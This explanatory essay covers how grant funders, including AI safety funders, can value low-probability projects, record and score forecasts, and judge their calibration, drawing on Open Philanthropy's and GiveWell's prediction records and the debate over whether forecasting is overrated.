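A project with a 5% chance of adoption is worth funding if adoption would be valuable enough. If the project costs $150,000, adoption would have to be worth $150,000 divided by 0.05, or $3 million, to break even. The table shows how this threshold changes with other assumptions.

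| Assumption about the invented project | Net cost | Gain in the chance of adoption | Value at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, and nobody else would do it | $150,000 | 5 points | $3.0 million |
| It overruns as much as the average past project | $240,000 | 5 points | $4.8 million |
| There is a 2% chance of the same result without the grant | $150,000 | 3 points | $5.0 million |
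| A published failure saves other teams some work | $115,000 | 5 points | $2.3 million |

The last row is the value of a negative result, which the FAS pilot left out to keep the task short. The probe has a 36% chance of reaching the large model and failing to transfer. If three other teams would each have wasted six weeks on the same idea, at $5,400 a week, writing up the result promptly would save them about $97,000. The expected saving is 36% of that, or $35,000, almost a quarter of the grant. This assumes the other teams read the write-up and believe it.

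Breaking even isn't enough if the funder has a better use for the money. If its next-best grant would produce $2 of value for every dollar, all of the break-even values double. The funder also has to estimate the dollar value of adoption, which is harder than estimating its probability. A probe that slightly improves one company's tests might be worth less than $1 million, while one that prevents a serious accident could be worth billions. Reasonable people could disagree about this value by a factor of 100, and refining the 5% probability estimate won't resolve that disagreement.

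Funders can still compare similar projects without settling on a price for adoption. If another team wants to build a probe for the same companies and has an 8% chance of adoption for $200,000, its project costs $25,000 per percentage point, compared with $30,000 for the invented project. Adoption is worth about the same in both cases, so its value cancels out. This works only when the two outcomes are close substitutes, and most of FutureSearch's 18 were not.

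### Many projects with small chances

A donor who funds only the invented project has a 95% chance of seeing no adoption. Funding more projects like it doesn't change the expected value per dollar, but it makes a complete failure less likely. With 20 such projects, at a total cost of $3 million, the chance of at least one adoption is 64%, and with 45 it is 90%. A small donor can get some of the same protection by giving to a fund, or by accepting that other donors are paying for the rest of the portfolio.

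These figures assume that the projects succeed or fail independently, but AI safety projects often depend on the same conditions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no company is willing to use an outside probe, and that otherwise each project has a 10% chance of adoption. Each project's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds falls from 64% to 44%. Funding hundreds more such projects wouldn't raise it above 50%. A funder can reduce this risk by supporting projects that rely on different assumptions, such as one whose users are governments and another that helps researchers directly.

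The case for a portfolio can also rest on one very large success. If nine in ten adoptions are worth $1 million each and the tenth is worth $50 million, the average adoption is worth $5.9 million, and each $150,000 grant has an expected value of $295,000, nearly twice its cost. But only one grant in 200 leads to the large success. A funder who makes 20 grants has about a 90% chance of missing it, in which case the portfolio will probably return far less than it cost.

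That funder may conclude that its strategy failed when it was only unlucky. It would need 139 grants, costing almost $21 million, to have an even chance of one large success. It could just as easily make the opposite mistake. If the chance of a large success is really one in 2,000, each grant has an expected value of about $75,000, half its cost, and 20 disappointing grants would look much the same. The funder therefore can't learn much about the quality of its forecasts from the total impact of a small portfolio. It can learn more by counting more frequent events, such as probes that transferred and companies that agreed to try one.

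## Recording and scoring forecasts

To learn from events like these, a funder has to write down its forecasts before it knows the results, then score them. Coefficient Giving has done this since early 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, the aim was to make explicit the predictions implicit in its decisions, so that staff could check them later. The results it published in 2022 showed that staff gave fairly sensible probabilities but were much worse at telling which events would happen.

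### Writing a question that someone can score

Open Philanthropy's grantmakers could add a table of predictions to the document recommending a grant. For each prediction, they entered an event, a probability and a date, and later marked it true, false or not assessed. A good record also includes the name of a judge chosen in advance, because forecasters may interpret an ambiguous result in their own favor.

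Vague wording can make a forecast impossible to score. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives examples from old studies. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast said that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it can't be scored because it didn't define "reliable". Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to score if the data are missing. Checking a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000 took some guesswork because the available sources had no figures for that exact year.

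*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) lists some of Open Philanthropy's predictions. The table shows two of them, rewritten with invented dates and thresholds.

| Original prediction | What is missing | Rewritten prediction | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%: the project finds "~100 geographically diverse advocates and groups" to fund | A date, how close to 100 is enough, and what counts as diverse | By 31 December 2027, the grantee will send the funder a list of at least 100 advocates and groups, with at least ten on each of four continents | A colleague who doesn't work on the grant |
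| 75%: an expert the funder trusts will think the work is "very good" after two years | The expert's name, and what "very good" means | On 1 December 2028, a named expert will rate the work at least 8 out of 10, on a scale that the funder defined in advance | The expert, or a named substitute |

The forecaster should re-estimate the probability after rewriting the question. A list of 95 names might have counted as "about 100" but not as "at least 100", so 70% may now be too high.

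One way to score outcomes that are hard to define is to ask an expert to rate them. Muehlhauser notes that a human judge can make almost any vague forecast scorable, though often at a prohibitive cost. *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm* suggests supplementing existing grantmaking in a similar way, by having forecasters predict what a future evaluator would say about a project.

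A question that is easy to score can still miss important aspects of a project. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, which presents FutureSearch's forecasts for AI safety proposals, warns that red flags get too little attention if they barely change the probability of the chosen outcome. Asking several questions about each grant reduces this problem. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers made between three and eight predictions per grant.

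For the invented project's transfer step, the researchers could write, "There is a 50% chance that, by week 21, the probe will correctly classify at least 75% of 1,000 test answers from the large model." They would name the model and have the colleague from their pre-mortem judge the result. They should also say how they will resolve the question if no probe works on the small model and they never attempt the transfer. The simplest rule is to cancel the question, since the 50% applies only if the earlier steps succeed.

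### Good calibration, low resolution

By 16 March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready to score. They had marked 743 of these true or false and given up on another 115, for example because the question was too vague or would have taken too long to check. The other 487 were overdue, mainly because staff usually waited to score predictions until a grant came up for renewal. So 45% of the predictions that were ready had no result, and these may differ from the ones marked true or false. A further 57 predictions had no end date, so nobody could mark them false.

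The average Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Prieto's slides, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), split it into calibration error, resolution and the uncertainty of the events:

$$0.004 - 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217$$

The last term depends only on how often the events happened. Of the 743 predictions, 382 (51%) came true, so this term is 0.51 × 0.49, or about 0.250. The other two terms come from grouping the predictions by their stated probability. The counts below are from Open Philanthropy, which put any prediction on the boundary between two groups in the lower one.

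| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 69 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 86 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 65 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

The calibration error is the average squared gap, across groups of forecasts, between the probability the staff predicted and how often the predicted outcome happened. A value of 0.004 is good, and is equivalent to missing by about 6 percentage points in every group.

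Resolution is the average squared gap between the share of each group's predictions that came true and the overall share, 51%. Predictions of 10% or less added a lot to resolution relative to their number, since only 11% of them came true. But almost two-thirds of all predictions were between 40% and 80%, where the shares were much closer to 51%. Resolution was 0.037, about 15% of the maximum of 0.25. Staff would get the same resolution if they sorted their predictions into two equal piles and 71% of one pile and 32% of the other came true.

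According to Prieto, Muehlhauser's explanation is that people can become well calibrated by learning the limits of their knowledge, but resolution requires researching each question. Open Philanthropy's staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. They may also have chosen questions they were unsure about. Prieto doubts that spending longer on each forecast would be worth the staff's time.

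A gap of 71% to 32% would still help a funder choose between grants, but these figures probably overstate how well the staff could do that. The predictions covered very different events, from a grantee hiring staff to researchers running a new kind of vaccine trial. Someone who knew only that grantees usually hire on schedule and that unusual trials are rare would get some resolution. To measure how well staff can compare grants, a funder has to ask the same question about each one, such as whether the team will deliver its main result by the end date.

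### The eight predictions above 90%

Prieto's summary describes the staff as well calibrated except on predictions above 90%, where only slightly more than half came true. That exception is based on eight predictions, five of which came true. Predictions of exactly 90% are counted in the next group down, where 83% came true.

With only eight predictions, the 90% interval for the true rate runs from 35% to 83%, using Open Philanthropy's own method. That whole range is below 90%, so the finding can't simply be dismissed. If the eight predictions averaged 95% and were independent, the chance of three or more failing would be less than 1%. But this group was the one that stood out among ten, and several of its predictions could be about the same grant, in which case they would not be independent.

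The low-probability predictions, where the data are better, also show signs of mild overconfidence. Predictions of 10% or less averaged 6%, but 11% of those events happened. Prieto's advice to make "almost certain" predictions less extreme is therefore sensible, though eight cases are too few to show how large the correction should be.

All these figures cover the funder's whole range of work, including farm animal welfare and health. Three-quarters of its focus areas had Brier scores better than 0.25, but Prieto gives no separate score for AI. A later review, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), covers 111 questions about AI, 69 of which had resolved by June 2023. But the funder commissioned those forecasts from Metaculus, a forecasting website, and they were about how fast AI would advance, not about grants. FutureSearch's forecasts are about AI safety grants,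 but they may not resolve until the end of 2028. There seems to be no public evidence yet of how well grantmakers predict the results of AI safety projects.

### GiveWell's review

GiveWell, which directs donations to global health and poverty programmes, found a similar pattern in a smaller record. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 resolved forecasts out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Events the researchers thought unlikely happened slightly more often than they expected, and events they thought likely happened slightly less often. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, and 25% of those events happened.

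GiveWell also learned that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines, including those for its own analyses. In January 2022 it funded a programme that puts chlorine dispensers near water sources. It gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 its best estimate of the programme's cost-effectiveness would be at least "6x to 8x" that of giving people cash. GiveWell didn't have enough new data by then to update its estimate, so it couldn't score the forecast. Even with new data, the wording could have made the forecast hard to score, because an estimate of 7x would be above the lower threshold but below the upper one.

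After the review, GiveWell decided to analyse its forecasts every year and train its researchers in forecasting. It had already gathered its forecasts into a database. It also started a forecasting tournament for staff and put some questions on Metaculus, with $2,250 in prizes for outsiders who left useful comments. According to *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell series*, three GiveWell researchers judged each comment without seeing who had written it.

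GiveWell has since gone further by comparing what its grants achieved with what it expected. One review in *Looking Back to Give Better* found that only about a third as many people were using the chlorine dispensers as GiveWell had estimated, and GiveWell didn't renew the funding. Another found that a vaccination programme in Nigeria had saved about 8,000 lives, twice the forecast. If GiveWell had recorded only whether the programme saved at least 4,000 lives, the answer would have been "true", with no record of the size of the error. Funders should therefore record the expected amount as well as the probability.

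### How much data calibration needs

A small funder will take years to find out how well calibrated it is. Suppose that 70% of the events in one group come true. To estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points, with 90% confidence, takes about 57 resolved forecasts:

$$n = \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.1^2} \approx 57$$

Here 1.645 is the number of standard errors on each side of the estimate that gives 90% confidence, and 0.1 is the margin of error. Halving the margin to 0.05 takes about 227 forecasts.

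Those figures assume independent outcomes, but forecasts about the same grant tend to succeed or fail together. If a funder makes five forecasts per grant and the outcomes within a grant have a correlation of 0.3, it needs about 125 forecasts from 25 grants. All 125 also have to be close to 70%, so a funder that uses the full range of probabilities will need many more.

The two invented researchers can learn even less from their main forecasts. If they make ten independent forecasts of 70% each, they should expect seven to come true. A perfectly calibrated team would see four or fewer come true about 5% of the time, so even a result that poor wouldn't prove that their forecasts were poorly calibrated.

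Researchers can get more data by forecasting small events, such as whether a training run will finish by Friday. If two researchers each make three such forecasts a week, they will have 156 after 26 weeks. They can also restate every forecast below 50% as its opposite, so that a 30% chance of finishing becomes a 70% chance of not finishing, which puts more forecasts into each probability group. However, this can hide optimism, because someone who is too sure of good outcomes and not sure enough of bad ones could look well calibrated overall.

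### When forecasters score themselves

At Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker who made a prediction usually scored it too. Prieto acknowledges that this could bias the results, even unintentionally, because staff could choose predictable events or settle ambiguous cases in their own favour.

Outside judges are difficult to use. Prieto points out that they would need confidential information and a lot of background knowledge, and that they could annoy grantees by asking for too much. It is easier to have a colleague rescore a random sample without seeing the original probabilities or verdicts. If a grantmaker has wrongly scored 10% of predictions, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of the errors.

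An independent judge also needs independent data. The estimate of how many people used the chlorine dispensers relied on the grantee's own surveys. When GiveWell and the grantee arranged separate surveys, they found far fewer users. In GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), Julie Faller, a programme director, attributes most of the difference to surveyors not following the written procedure, for example in choosing which households to visit. In the invented probe example, the judge would get independent data by running the saved probe on test answers that the team has never seen.

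### Easy questions and inflated probabilities

Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions. Muehlhauser's example is predicting that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years.

One remedy is to compare each forecast with a simple baseline, such as the base rate for similar grants or a guess by someone who has read only a summary. If a grantmaker scores 0.10 and the baseline scores 0.09, the questions were easy and the grantmaker's knowledge added nothing. Funders can also have someone other than the forecaster write the questions. Open Philanthropy's staff probably didn't choose many near-certainties, since those would have raised their resolution, but they may have asked many questions with probabilities close to 50%.

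A grantmaker who wants a grant to go ahead has a reason to overstate its chances of success. The Brier score penalizes this only weakly. If someone believes a project has a 60% chance of success and writes 80%, their expected score gets worse by 0.04. Few people would care about that if the higher figure helped get a project they favor approved.

Tying pay or promotion to the score would strengthen the incentive, but would also encourage people to choose easy questions and score them generously. Prieto is "very scared" of this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it. It would be safer to base the funding decision on forecasts by a colleague with no stake in the grant, and to use the grantmaker's own forecasts for learning.

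Applicants can respond strategically too. In the earlier example, a funder adds 40% to every timeline, so a team that expects to need 31 weeks writes 22. Suppose the team is also optimistic and takes 43 weeks. The funder will then record a project that took almost twice as long as planned. If it raises its correction to match, the next such team will write 16 weeks, and the estimates will get less and less useful.

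To avoid this, the funder can base its forecast on how long similar projects took rather than the applicant's estimate. It can then adjust for team size and the amount of work, which applicants can't change as easily as a date.

### Do training and feedback help?

The best evidence that people can learn to forecast better comes from outside grantmaking. Open Philanthropy cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that selecting good forecasters, training them and combining their forecasts can improve accuracy, including on elections and geopolitical crises. Those forecasters mostly answered questions that resolved within months, and other people wrote the questions.

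Open Philanthropy's own results are less encouraging. Many of its staff had done several hours of calibration training, and it gave them charts of their past accuracy, but Prieto saw no sign that their forecasts were improving. The training may still have helped, since there was no comparison group of untrained staff. Feedback was also slow, because about half of the predictions were about outcomes more than two years away.

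Calibration training could also have improved the forecasts only slightly, since perfect calibration would have lowered the Brier score from 0.217 to 0.213. Doubling the resolution would have lowered it to 0.180. A funder whose forecasts look like Open Philanthropy's should therefore spend any extra time learning more about each project, for example from the applicant's past work or a small test of the riskiest step.

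### Is forecasting overrated?

Some people doubt that recording forecasts leads to better decisions. Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold, argues in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with few clear results. He says he can point to hens freed from cages and lives saved from malaria, but not to important decisions that forecasts have clearly improved. He thinks people keep forecasting partly because it is fun and makes them feel productive.

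The $100 million is a rough figure. The Swift Centre, one of the organisations on Abramovitch's list, replied that it had never received the millions he attributed to it, and he agreed to correct this. Most of the money went to forecasting websites, research and tools, which cost much more than having a grantmaker write down five probabilities. If writing and scoring them takes an hour of staff time at $100, that is less than 0.1% of a $150,000 grant.

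The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which depends on this kind of funding, said that forecasts from one of its tournaments partly inspired Open Philanthropy to fund the development of better AI benchmarks. The forecasters had predicted that AI systems would soon master most existing ones. The institute says that much of its other influence is confidential, so outsiders can't judge it. The public example doesn't show that Open Philanthropy would have chosen differently without the forecasts, or that the new grants were better.

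A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which has funded forecasting, partly agreed with Abramovitch. He thinks further work on precise calibration is probably not worthwhile, because no important institution would act differently on a 63% forecast than on a 65% one. But he sees value in the work that goes into a forecast, such as finding good questions and bringing disagreements into the open. If he is right, a funder could benefit from writing forecasts even with too few to measure its calibration.

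Abramovitch's objection is strongest when forecasts aren't connected to a decision. According to Prieto's slides, some Open Philanthropy staff saw little value in writing predictions for this reason. Prieto also points out that good foresight doesn't guarantee good decisions, because an event's probability doesn't measure its importance. For the invented project, a forecast of the transfer result is useful because the team will skip the baselines if accuracy is below 75%. A forecast of how many people will read its blog post probably wouldn't change any decision.

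Coefficient Giving closed its separate Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. But it still supports some forecasting projects through its other funds, and its grantmakers still make predictions about their own grants. The closure therefore doesn't show whether those predictions are useful.

The economist Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform for forecasting social science results, replied to Abramovitch that she knew of no randomised trial of whether forecasts improve decisions, though she was working on one. A funder with enough applications could run a small trial. It would collect forecasts for every proposal, show its decision makers the forecasts for a random half, and compare the two sets of choices. If the choices were just as good without the forecasts, the funder could stop collecting them.
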